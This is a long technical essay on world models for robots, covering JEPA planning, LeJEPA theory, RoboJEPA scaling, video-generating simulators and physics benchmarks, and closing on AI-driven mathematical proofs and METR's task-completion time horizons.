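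2. The camera takes a picture of the present scene, which the encoder turns into $z$. The robot also reports its gripper's position and state, $s$.
3. The program draws 800 candidate movements at random, none longer than about 13 centimetres.
4. For each candidate $a$, the predictor estimates the representation that would follow. The program scores it by its distance from the goal, $\lVert P(a; s, z) - z_g \rVert_1$, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists.
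5. The program keeps the candidates with the lowest scores and draws new ones close to them. It does this ten times.
6. The robot makes the chosen movement, takes a new picture and returns to step 2.

The predictions don't have to be very accurate for this to work. In one test, the movement with the best score went in the right direction but only about half as far as it should have. The robot can make up the difference by taking an extra step.

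Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two labs that don't appear in DROID, without collecting any data there. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns images and a goal directly into movements. Octo had learned from more than a million robot recordings, and they trained it further on DROID. Each lab ran 10 trials per task, and the table gives the average success rates.

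| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

With 20 trials per task, these rates are rough. Thirteen successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 43 to 82 per cent. The robot succeeded more often at placing the box than at grasping it, even though it has to grasp the box before placing it. Some of this may be chance, but the robot also had more help in the pick-and-place trials. A person supplied three goal images, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place, and the robot worked towards them for 4, 10 and 4 steps respectively. So a person had already divided the task into subgoals,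 a step that LeCun's 2022 paper leaves unsolved.

### The comparison with Cosmos

In the second lab only, the researchers also planned with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia that they had adapted to predict the results of robot actions. Cosmos succeeded in 80 per cent of reaching trials but never completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded at pick-and-place 80 per cent of the time with the cup and 50 per cent with the box. Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds. At 18 movements per task, that adds up to more than an hour for Cosmos and about five minutes for V-JEPA 2-AC.

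The difference in speed per prediction is even larger, because Cosmos considered 80 candidates in each round and V-JEPA 2-AC considered 800. Cosmos needed about 0.3 seconds per prediction and V-JEPA 2-AC about 0.002, which makes V-JEPA 2-AC 150 times faster. The comparison is strong evidence that predicting representations takes less computation than generating video, but weaker evidence that V-JEPA 2-AC's predictions were better, since Cosmos might have done better with more candidates. Assran and colleagues believed theirs was the first reported attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so nobody had yet worked out how best to do it.

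Although the robots worked in new rooms without new training, another limitation is that they did not work with every camera position. The system has to work out from ordinary pictures which way the arm will move when it gets a command, and this is often impossible because the robot's base is out of view. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked, then used it in all their experiments.

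### Smaller models and what they fail to record

LeWorldModel has only 15 million parameters and learns its encoder and predictor together from images and actions. Training takes a few hours on one graphics processor. The loss has two terms, the prediction error and SIGReg. The model summarises a frame in 192 numbers, whereas V-JEPA 2 uses about 360,000. Planning takes less than a second and is up to 48 times faster than with DINO-WM, which uses a large pretrained image encoder.

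Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel in four simulated environments. It beat both DINO-WM and PLDM at pushing a block into position and at moving a two-jointed arm to a target. DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube in three dimensions. LeWorldModel did worst in the simplest environment, where an agent moves between two rooms. The researchers suggest that this is because SIGReg spreads the representation over many dimensions when the agent's position needs only two. They also measured the model's prediction error when something strange happened. The error jumped when an object suddenly moved to another place, but rose much less when an object changed colour. Developmental psychologists use similar tests of surprise to find out what infants expect.

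But a model can predict well without its representations containing what a robot needs. In *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to read the physical state of a simulated robot from LeWorldModel's representations. Their estimates of the gripper's rotation about the vertical axis barely correlated with the true values (at most 0.11). When they also trained the encoder to output the robot's own joint and gripper readings, the correlation rose to 0.98. LeCun's 2022 paper had recommended adding such training targets.

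Distances between representations can mislead a planner too. If an agent is just across a wall from its goal, the two positions look similar. Walking to the door at first makes the agent look further from its goal, so the planner may keep it where it is. Destrade and colleagues trained the encoder so that distance reflected the number of steps to the goal. The success rate rose from 89 to 96 per cent in the better of two versions of a task with a wall and a door, and from 54 to 63 per cent in mazes.

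### The theorem of Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero

It would help to know when a JEPA's representation matches the real variables of a scene, such as the positions of the objects in it. In May 2026, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, gave conditions under which LeJEPA recovers those variables almost exactly. In their setting, a list of $N$ hidden numbers, $z$, describes the state of the world. Some unknown and possibly very tangled process turns these into an image, and the encoder turns the image into $N$ numbers of its own, $h(z)$. The theorem assumes that:

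- each hidden variable follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, independently of the others
- between one observation and the next, every variable changes according to $z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$, where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two observations
- SIGReg has succeeded, so the representations form a round Gaussian cloud

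LeJEPA trains the representations of the two observations to be close to each other, without a separate predictor. Klindt and colleagues prove that the average squared distance between them is at least $2(1-\rho)N$. The encoder reaches this minimum only if $h(z) = Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The representation then contains all the real variables without distortion, although its axes may point in different directions.

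The proof works by showing that any distortion makes a feature less predictable. Take one number in the representation, scaled to have variance 1. It can be split into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares $w_1, w_2, w_3, \ldots$ of the variance. In this Gaussian world, the linear part has correlation $\rho$ between the two observations, the quadratic part $\rho^2$ and the cubic part $\rho^3$. The correlation for the whole feature is

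$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \cdots,$$

which is at most $\rho$ and equals $\rho$ only when the feature is entirely linear.

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.9 and a feature is 80 per cent linear and 20 per cent quadratic. Its correlation is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.81 = 0.882,$$

compared with 0.9 for an undistorted feature. The loss for one feature is twice the difference between 1 and its correlation, so the distorted feature has a loss of 0.236 and the undistorted one 0.2. Training therefore favours the undistorted feature.

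Real training never reaches the exact minimum, so the researchers also prove a limit on the representation's error when the loss is slightly above it. In this example, the excess loss is 0.036. Dividing this excess by $2\rho(1-\rho)$, which is 0.18, gives 0.2, which equals the quadratic share. The theorem then limits the average squared error to $0.2 + 0.2^2 = 0.24$, and the actual error is about 0.21.

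A further result is that planning with the representation gives the same plan as planning with the real variables if the representation is a rotated copy of them and the cost of a plan doesn't change under rotation. LeWorldModel's cost, the ordinary squared distance, meets this condition, but V-JEPA 2-AC's cost is a sum of absolute differences, which depends on where the axes point. For example, a difference of (1, 0) has a sum of 1, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71), which has a sum of 1.41. V-JEPA 2 also relies on a slowly updated copy of the encoder instead of SIGReg, so the theorem doesn't explain its success with robots.

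### What a Gaussian world leaves out

Few real scenes fit these assumptions. A light is either on or off, so its state doesn't follow a bell curve. A cup on a tray moves when the tray does, so their positions aren't independent. A robot's joints have limits, and some variables change much faster than others. No encoder can recover the contents of a closed dishwasher from a picture that doesn't show them. Klindt and colleagues prove that the Gaussian assumption is essential within the class of worlds they study, where the variables are independent and random noise is added at each step. With any other distribution, the best representation may be distorted.

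With artificial data that met the assumptions, LeJEPA recovered up to 2,048 variables almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it on pictures of a simulated arm with two joints and scored how close the representation was to a linear function of the joint angles, with 1 as a perfect score. When the arm's positions were drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution, the score reached 0.95. When the arm was reaching for targets, the overall score never rose above 0.5. The researchers recommend collecting data through something close to random wandering. A robot can do this, but internet videos mostly show people doing things on purpose.

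The theorem also leaves out actions, so it covers how a scene changes on its own but not how it responds when a robot pushes something. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) pointed out this gap in July and studies when the effect of an action can be recovered. *MA-JEPA* (2026) extends the theorem to a Gaussian world with a fixed set of possible actions. With enough data, one can estimate the effect of each action that occurs in the recordings, but the estimate for an action that never occurs is an arbitrary placeholder. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) develops a theory for worlds in which actions influence hidden causal states and derives a training method from it.

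The leftover rotation can also mix information about separate objects. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, give the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving the knife next to it. After a rotation, one number in the representation might be the sum of the cup's position and the knife's, and another the difference. The two numbers together still determine both positions, but changing either one alone moves both objects. No statistic of the cloud can reveal this, because a round cloud looks the same after any rotation.

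Zheng and colleagues look at the images instead. The cup's position affects some parts of the picture and the knife's position affects others, while the sum of the two affects both sets. Their method searches for the rotation in which each number affects as little of the picture as possible. They prove that this recovers the separate variables if no two variables affect exactly the same parts of the picture and their effects don't cancel out. The method can be applied to a trained encoder, but it still relies on the earlier theorem to recover the variables up to a rotation.

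### RoboJEPA

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., October 2026) tested whether robot world models improve predictably with size, as language models do. The researchers combined 23 public datasets from 12 types of robot, including 6,692 hours with recorded actions, roughly a hundred times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC had. They trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters, using a frozen encoder from the newer V-JEPA 2.1.

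They measured how far the predicted representations were from the real ones over nine steps, in scenes that the models had not seen. The lowest error reached with a given amount of training computation, $C$, followed the curve

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\alpha - \gamma \ln C}.$$

Here $E$ is the error that would remain no matter how much computation was used, and $A$, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are constants fitted to the results. The researchers fitted the curve to models with up to 2 billion parameters and used it to predict the errors of models with 4 billion and 8 billion. On real robot data, the predictions were off by 0.0006, compared with 0.002 for an ordinary power law, in which $\gamma$ is zero.

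The curve also suggests that this approach has little left to gain from more computation. With the published constants for real robots, the part of the error that more computation can remove is about 0.07 at $10^{20}$ operations, 0.016 at $10^{22}$ and 0.005 at $10^{23}$, while the part it can't remove is 0.218. Zholus and colleagues conclude that the models are close to saturation and need more varied data, since training already goes through the same recordings several times. But the limit isn't fixed, because the estimate of the part that computation can't remove fell when they trained the models to predict ten steps ahead from their own output instead of two and used some higher-resolution images.

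In simulated kitchens, abilities appeared in a sensible order as training computation increased:

| Ability | Training computation (operations) |
|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | About $10^{20}$ |
| Move it while holding an object | About $3 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Reach around an obstacle | From $10^{21}$, levelling off near $10^{22}$ |
| Push an object towards a target | About $10^{22}$ |

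Larger models were reliably better at reaching around an obstacle only after the longer-range training. Before that, a model with 300 million parameters could do better than one with a billion. The standard for pushing was fairly low, since a trial counted as a success if the object moved towards its target at all.

The researchers then tested the models on a real arm and gave them only a photograph of the final result. They ran two VLAs, π0-FAST and π0.5, on the same tasks with written instructions. These are the success rates:

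| Model | Grasp | Lift | Pick-and-place |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion | 67% | 50% | 27% |

Zholus and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The VLAs received a different kind of goal and had extra training on DROID, whereas RoboJEPA learned from a mixture that included DROID. DROID consists mostly of pick-and-place tasks and rarely includes words such as "lift". This may explain why π0.5 did well on what should be the hardest task and failed at an easier one. A robot that can pick up an object and put it somewhere else can presumably lift it, so the 0 per cent probably reflects trouble with the instruction. RoboJEPA takes no instructions, so it avoids that problem, but someone has to photograph the finished task before the robot begins.

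RoboJEPA's 27 per cent on pick-and-place is well below V-JEPA 2-AC's 80 and 65 per cent, although RoboJEPA is far larger and had much more robot data. The setups differed in many ways, most obviously in that V-JEPA 2-AC had intermediate goal images. Larger models helped somewhat, since those with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object. Dividing a task into steps still seems to be a weakness of planning with JEPAs.

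### Separate objects and direct control

Representing the objects in a scene separately can improve planning. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) does this and reports a success rate of 86.1 per cent on a set of robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2 per cent for V-JEPA 2.1. Replacing only V-JEPA 2.1's predictor with a better one raised its rate to 58.3 per cent, so separating the objects can't account for the whole improvement.

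Other researchers use JEPA training without planning. They train a controller both to imitate human demonstrations and to predict the representation of what it will see next. *JEPA Policy* (2026) tested such a controller on a real two-armed robot. The controller succeeded in 66.9 per cent of trials across five tasks, compared with 54.7 per cent for the next best method, and took about 20 milliseconds to choose its movements. This approach is much closer to LeCun's fast Mode-1 than to the slow search in V-JEPA 2-AC.

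These controllers still depend heavily on having seen similar conditions in training. *La-JEPA* (2026) trained one to predict V-JEPA 2.1's representations along with its own actions, and tested it on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks. After training only on demonstrations in tidy scenes, the medium-sized version of the controller succeeded in 86 per cent of trials in tidy scenes and 35 per cent in scenes with random variations. When the training demonstrations included such variations, it succeeded in more than 91 per cent of trials in both kinds of scene.

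## Video-generating world models and tests of physical understanding

JEPAs are a minority approach to world models. Most systems generate what a camera would see next, in the hope that a network can only do this well by learning how the world works. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, sorted 163 systems by method and counted 100 that generate predictions with the methods behind today's video and text generators, and only 5 JEPAs. The count favours generators because the survey leaves out networks that only learn representations.

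### Training an agent inside its own predictions

Researchers first built such models so that agents could practise in them. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in a paper also called *World Models*, used three parts to play simple video games:

- The encoder learned to represent each frame by redrawing the frame from its representation.
- The forecaster predicted the next representation from the current one, the agent's action and a memory of earlier frames. It gave probabilities instead of a single prediction.
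- The controller, a simple linear formula, chose the action.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained the parts one after another, starting with recordings of the real game. The forecaster could then replace the game, generating a possible next state each time the controller chose an action. They called this a "hallucinated dream". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the system was the first to reach the score that counts as solving CarRacing, a driving game. It also reports that in VizDoom, a shooting game, a controller trained only in the dream worked in the real game.

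One weakness of this design, as *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) points out, was that the encoder interpreted each frame without any memory of earlier ones. The Dreamer systems, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, train the encoder and forecaster together. At each step the model makes two estimates of the state $s_t$. The prior uses only the previous state and action, while the posterior also uses the new image, $x_t$. In simplified form, training reduces

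$$-\ln p(x_t \mid s_t) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, x_t)\,\Vert\,p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big).$$

The first term is large when the model can't reconstruct the image from the state. The second measures how far the prior, $p$, is from the posterior, $q$. If a ball rolls behind a box and comes out where the prior predicted, the second term is small. The model also learns to predict rewards.

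*DreamTest* (2026) explains that Dreamer needs only the prior to imagine a future. It starts from a recorded state, lets the agent's policy choose actions, and predicts the states and rewards that follow. Training then adjusts the policy to earn more predicted reward. Because the agent practises in advance, it can act quickly, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC searches again before every movement. Wang and colleagues report that the second version of Dreamer reached human level on Atari games and that the third learned in more than 150 environments without manual tuning. Other researchers have used Dreamer to train a real robot.

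An agent trained inside a world model can practise without acting in the real world, but it also learns from the model's errors. It may discover an action that earns a high reward only because the model mispredicts the result. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, suspect that something like this happened to TD-MPC2, a system that learns both a world model and a policy. It had to learn from recordings alone how to push a block into position, and succeeded in 12 per cent of trials, compared with 94 per cent for LeWorldModel. The researchers think TD-MPC2 chose actions unlike any in the recordings, for which its predictions were unreliable.

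These early successes also don't show that a machine has to generate images. Dreamer reconstructs images during training, but it predicts future states in compact representations. Google DeepMind's MuZero learned to predict only the quantities it needed for planning, and still played several games at a superhuman level without being given their rules, as Zidan and colleagues note.

### Genie and World Labs

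Newer systems generate the pictures themselves and let a person or program act in them. Google DeepMind's first Genie learned from internet videos that had no record of anyone's actions. It inferred a code for the action that might have caused each change between frames, and a player could then use these codes like the buttons on a game controller. According to TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind’s Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*, Genie 2 could keep a world going for up to 20 seconds and did not respond in real time. Genie 3 responds in real time for several minutes and retains up to a minute of what it has already shown.

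*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the newest version of Genie on 27 October. It generates sound as well as pictures, and a user can change the weather or add a character by typing. Google DeepMind lists limitations similar to those of Genie 3. Interaction lasts a few minutes, and objects can change or drift, especially in longer sessions. The company has given it only to selected testers so far.

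Google DeepMind also shows Genie 4 simulating a robot. A language model, Gemini 4 Argon, plans a task and passes each step to Genie as a caption while the video is running. The demonstration is attractive, but it doesn't yet test the plan. If the caption describes a robot picking up a pipette, Genie is supposed to show that happening, but controlling a robot requires predicting whether a particular movement of its fingers would actually pick up the pipette.

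Fei-Fei Li's company, World Labs, is pursuing what Li calls "spatial intelligence", and she regards world models as the way to achieve it. Its *Marble* (2025) creates three-dimensional scenes that users can export to other software. Marble's successor, *Atlas* (2026), was trained on text, images, video and 3D data. Atlas assigns each input image a position in space, then generates the view from any other camera position. It can produce a minute of high-resolution video, and it typically needs only two or three photographs to reconstruct a real place faithfully. World Labs demonstrated a real-time version on 5 November and released Atlas a week later.

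Moving a camera changes the view without changing the scene, so this skill is some way from predicting what happens when a robot pushes something. Li recognises the difference in a June essay, which the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 published in translation as *李飞飞最新万字长文* (2026). She divides world models into renderers (which output pixels), simulators (the state of the world) and planners (actions), and regards simulators as the underrated link between the other two. In September, the chip company AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion (Oreskovic, 2026, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*). World Labs (2026) expects to complete the deal by the end of the year.

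### The case for generating everything

The best argument for generating video is that nobody knows in advance which details will matter, and a generator has to account for whatever appears in the picture. If a model has to show a glass falling off a table convincingly in thousands of different rooms, learning something about falling seems easier than memorising every case.

The second argument is that world models could supply training data for robots. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced Genie 2, it said that a shortage of rich and varied training environments had held back work on embodied agents. In *Genie 3*, Ball and Spencer say that generated worlds could offer agents an unlimited curriculum, and they call world models a stepping stone to AGI. A robot could practise in a million generated kitchens before it entered a real one. This would weaken the bottleneck claim considerably,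 since scarce data is one of the main reasons to expect robots to arrive late.

LeCun replies that controlling a system is a different problem from producing video of it. In a podcast interview quoted by ABC News, he described a world model as something that enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". A video generator only has to show a plausible future, but a robot needs to know what its own action would cause. Suppose a gripper sometimes slips off a cup. A generator that always shows the cup rising would produce a plausible video every time, but a robot that practised with it would never learn to grip better.

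Wang and colleagues make a related criticism. They found that only 6 of the 163 systems let another program ask for the state of an object, such as its position or weight, while the simulation is running. Conventional physics simulators routinely provide this. In Li's terms, most of these systems are closer to renderers than to simulators.

### Does generated video obey physics?

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) tests video generators on 40 tasks covering mechanics, fluids, light, heat, electromagnetism and surface tension. For each task, a generator receives a starting image and a description of what should happen next. A program checks whether the relevant event is visible in the resulting video, then measures whether it follows a physical rule chosen beforehand. Eight generators each made four videos per task, for a total of 1,280, and the best generator scored 57.76 out of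 100. The natural baseline is footage of real events rather than human performance, since people can't generate video. Real footage should score close to 100 if the measurements are sound.

*PhyGround* (2026) used human judges instead. None of the eight video generators it tested got an overall rating above 3.3 out of 5, although half of that rating was for general quality, not physics. The generators averaged 2.79 for the behaviour of solid objects, lower than for fluids (3.08) or light (3.24). This is a problem for robotics, where most tasks consist of moving solid objects.

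Generators also seem to do better when the cause is visible. *What-If World* (2026) changes one physical factor at a time and scores how well the videos reflect the change. The average score was 40.4 per cent for the strength of a force, which usually has an obvious effect on speed, but 14.2 per cent for friction, which is hard to see in a still image. Friction is arguably no harder to simulate than force, so this suggests the generators rely more on familiar appearances than on the underlying physics.

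The most relevant test for LeCun's argument is WorldOracle, which gives world models the starting image and recorded movements of a real robot, then compares their videos with what happened. *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026) describes one case in which the real arm missed a piece of fruit but the generated arm lifted it. The seven models tested routinely made this kind of mistake. Nvidia's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the position of the arm but only 45.4 for the position of the object it was handling. O'Shei attributes this to training data in which most grasps succeed.

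The errors also build up. Cosmos 3 scored 54.0 for visual accuracy over the first 30 seconds and 26.6 over complete recordings. But the score of another model, GE-Sim 2.0, fell only from 73.9 to 63.3, so such a steep decline is not inevitable for a generator.

A video can therefore look good and still get the physics wrong. Making the generators larger has not solved this problem, according to earlier experiments cited in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026). When researchers asked video generators to extend simple mechanics beyond the range of their training data, the generators imitated the nearest training example.

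### Pixels against representations

A different kind of test measures whether a network can recognise impossible events, regardless of how good its own videos look. Psychologists test infants this way by showing them a toy that vanishes behind a screen and checking whether they stare longer than they do at a possible event. IntPhys, a benchmark for machines, uses pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible. A system that predicts what comes next passes if its prediction error is larger for the impossible video. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Garrido and colleagues in which networks that predicted representations passed such tests, while networks that predicted pixels stayed closer to chance. This was good evidence for LeCun's approach of predicting representations.

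Esmati and colleagues then looked inside three video generators and got the opposite result. Such a generator starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a video. If $Z_t$ is the partly finished video, the network supplies the direction of change:

$$\frac{dZ_t}{dt} = v(Z_t, t),$$

with noise at $t = 0$ and the finished video at $t = 1$. The researchers took IntPhys videos, and others from a similar benchmark called InfLevel, and ran this equation backwards, recording the network's internal activity on the way from video to noise. Next they trained a simple linear classifier to tell possible videos from impossible ones using only that activity, and tested it on videos it had not seen.

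The classifier averaged 81 per cent accuracy with the generator WAN-1.3B, compared with 71 per cent with a V-JEPA 2 encoder and 50 per cent for guessing. All three generators beat all four encoders in the comparison. Accuracy was only 50 per cent with the compressed video that enters the generator, so the generator's processing must have made the difference detectable. The generator had learned something about physics that its videos don't reliably show.

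This weakens the claim that a network has to predict representations in order to learn physics, but it doesn't show that generators understand physics better. The classifier learned from labelled examples of impossible events, whereas Garrido's method relies on the network's prediction error. The 81 and 71 per cent figures are also averages over all of each network's layers, which lowers the score of a network that keeps the information in only a few of them.

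The choice of classifier also matters, because a linear one can miss most of what a network has recorded. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) tested the best layer of each network on pairs of nearly identical videos. With a linear classifier, networks in the V-JEPA family scored 43 to 48 per cent. With a classifier that could follow changes over time, they scored more than 93 per cent, and the other kinds of network improved similarly.

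Generators and encoders both do poorly on IntPhys 2, a harder version with more complex scenes. Esmati and colleagues found that both scored roughly 55 to 68 per cent, while people were almost always right when the benchmark's makers tested them in 2025. Representations have a clearer advantage in choosing a robot's movements, because they made planning with V-JEPA 2-AC much faster than with Cosmos.

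### A change of background colour

Models that predict representations have their own weaknesses. The finding of brittleness that came from LeCun's circle in late May appears to be the one in *stable-worldmodel*, which LeCun co-wrote. Maes and colleagues tested three such models, two of them JEPAs, on pushing a T-shaped block into position in a simulator. They then changed the appearance of the scene without any retraining. These are some of the success rates:

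| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Background colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Colour of the pusher | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Size of the block | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Shape of the pusher | 26% | 52% | 18% |

These trials were harder than standard ones even without a change; the same models succeed in 94, 78 and 92 per cent of standard trials. But a new background colour has no effect on how the block moves, and a model that had learned only the physics of pushing would ignore it. The result casts doubt on the idea that predicting representations makes a network discard irrelevant detail. When the background never varies in training, nothing trains the network to ignore it.

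Maes and colleagues also found that the size of a model's prediction errors only weakly predicts whether its plan will succeed. Lower prediction error, which RoboJEPA's researchers used to measure progress, may therefore not improve control.

The brittleness varies between models and tasks. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) repeated this kind of test with a cube-moving task. DINO-WM did almost as well as usual after every change, while a new background or camera angle reduced LeWorldModel's success rate to close to the 48 per cent that random movements achieve. This is probably because DINO-WM's encoder was pretrained on a large and varied collection of images, whereas LeWorldModel learned only from the task. Video generators could supply some of that variety. Changing the colour of a wall doesn't require correct physics, so generated scenes might make robots less sensitive to changes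 in appearance even while the generators still get grasping wrong.

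## The case that reasoning can advance without a body

Some researchers expect AI to transform the economy before any robot can reliably clear a dinner table. They usually accept that machines are worse at physical work than at reasoning, but deny that AI has to master the physical world first.

### Research first, robots later

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People do a large share of the economy's valuable work at a computer.
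2. Research, including research on AI, is mostly work of this kind.
3. An AI that can do research can help solve the remaining problems in robotics.
4. Physical skill can therefore be a later product of advanced AI, and needn't be a precondition for it.

The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37 per cent of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46 per cent of wages. This supports the first step, although more than half of wages went to jobs that must be done at least partly in person.

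The second step applies more to some fields than others. A chemist needs a laboratory, but a typical experiment in AI research is a training run, which an AI can start by typing a command.

The third step is awkward for LeCun, because if robots mainly lack a better way of learning, as he thinks, LLMs may help to find one. His group's work on JEPAs consists largely of mathematics, code and training runs. Models as small as LeWorldModel are cheap to train, so an AI could test a great many variations on machines that laboratories already own. Progress in LLMs could therefore bring AGI forward even if AGI requires a different method, and someone who accepts the necessity claim still has to account for LLMs in a forecast.

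The step is weaker if robots mainly lack data. Reasoning alone won't produce the touch recordings that Brooks says are missing. An AI could design better sensors and decide what to record, but people or robots would still have to handle objects to make the recordings.

### Waves, needles and a mistaken consensus

The best evidence that AI can do research comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 proposal by Christopher Sogge about how sharply waves can focus. A wave may focus very strongly, but only briefly, so it is much less concentrated at a typical moment than when its focus is sharpest (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*).

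Suppose a circular ripple of width $\delta$ runs inwards to a point at speed 1. The peak lasts for a time of about $\delta$. Mathematicians can measure how concentrated the wave is by averaging the $p$-th power of its height and taking the $p$-th root. If they average over one unit of time as well as over space, the result is smaller than at the moment of sharpest focus by a factor of about

$$\delta^{1/p}.$$

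With $\delta = 0.0001$ and $p = 4$, the factor is 0.1. Roughly, the local smoothing conjecture is that when $p$ is large enough, the worst-case limit on any wave improves by about this much. A counterexample might consist of many beams, travelling in different directions, that keep overlapping. Such overlaps link local smoothing to the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle to face every direction. The Kakeya conjecture would follow from the local smoothing conjecture.

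Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019. OpenAI's proof covers every dimension, and 杨 reports that it depends on a newly constructed auxiliary equation. The system produced the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day.

OpenAI also published a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that certain logic puzzles can't be solved in much less than exponential time. Computer scientists had widely believed the hypothesis, and hundreds of papers assumed it. A system that only repeated the prevailing opinion in its training text would have described the hypothesis as true. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the new manuscripts as raw research data that outside experts will help turn into understanding.

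These results are much weaker evidence about perception. A system can prove a theorem about all waves without predicting what any particular wave will do or recognising one on a pond. The same is true of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI announced a solution in September and wrote it out fully in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). A robot pouring tea has to estimate where the tea is about to go, and a theorem about the equations doesn't supply that estimate.

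OpenAI's release of 6 October gives a better idea of how often AI succeeds than famous successes do, because the company also disclosed how many problems it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model attempted 4,000 open problems and that OpenAI published results on 372, or 9 per cent. The model completely solved 63 per cent of those, or about 6 per cent of all the problems it tried. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. A 6 per cent success rate is extraordinary for open problems in mathematics, where failed attempts do no damage, though it would be poor for a household robot.

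### What Claude contributed to the Riemann proof

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge on what he and Claude each contributed to their joint proof. Alpöge says he chose the starting point. He wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he found the corresponding situation for the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him. For one step of the proof, Claude suggested repeating a standard construction called a theta lift $\sqrt{X}$ times for a sum of length $X$, which means a thousand times for a sum of a million terms. Alpöge expected this detail to astonish other mathematicians.

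His timeline of the advances runs from 6 October to 16 November. The method also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. Mowshowitz reports that the forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was still 2035 just before the announcement, and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

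Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof would take up more than 250,000 pages. Nobody could check it by reading it through. The Lean community blog explains how volunteers made sure that it proved the right statement. Lean's mathematical library already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Two of the programs that checked the steps also come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false step.

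This is strong evidence that a system trained mainly on symbols can develop new ideas and combine them in a very long argument. It is weaker evidence that AI can run a research programme alone, because a leading number theorist chose the problem and the initial approach. The proof was extremely difficult, but Claude never had to deal with a blurred image, a slipping grip or a mistake it couldn't undo.

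Supporters of the embodied view can reply that Claude learned from people who have bodies. Perhaps human mathematics grew out of counting objects and moving through space, and the model inherited the result. Even if so, the claim that a body is necessary becomes much less important for forecasts, because people have already had the bodily experience and written down much of what they learned. A new system may not need to repeat that experience.

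### Software tasks that take a day or more

Software tests a different ability, which is getting a long job done. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures it with a time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then fit a curve to a model's successes and failures, which one can write as

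$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $P(t)$ is the model's chance of success and $k$ is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is $h$, because the chance is one half when $t = h$. If $h$ is eight hours and $k$ is 1 (invented figures), the model completes 80 per cent of two-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 32-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, so it doesn't mean that the model itself works for eight hours.

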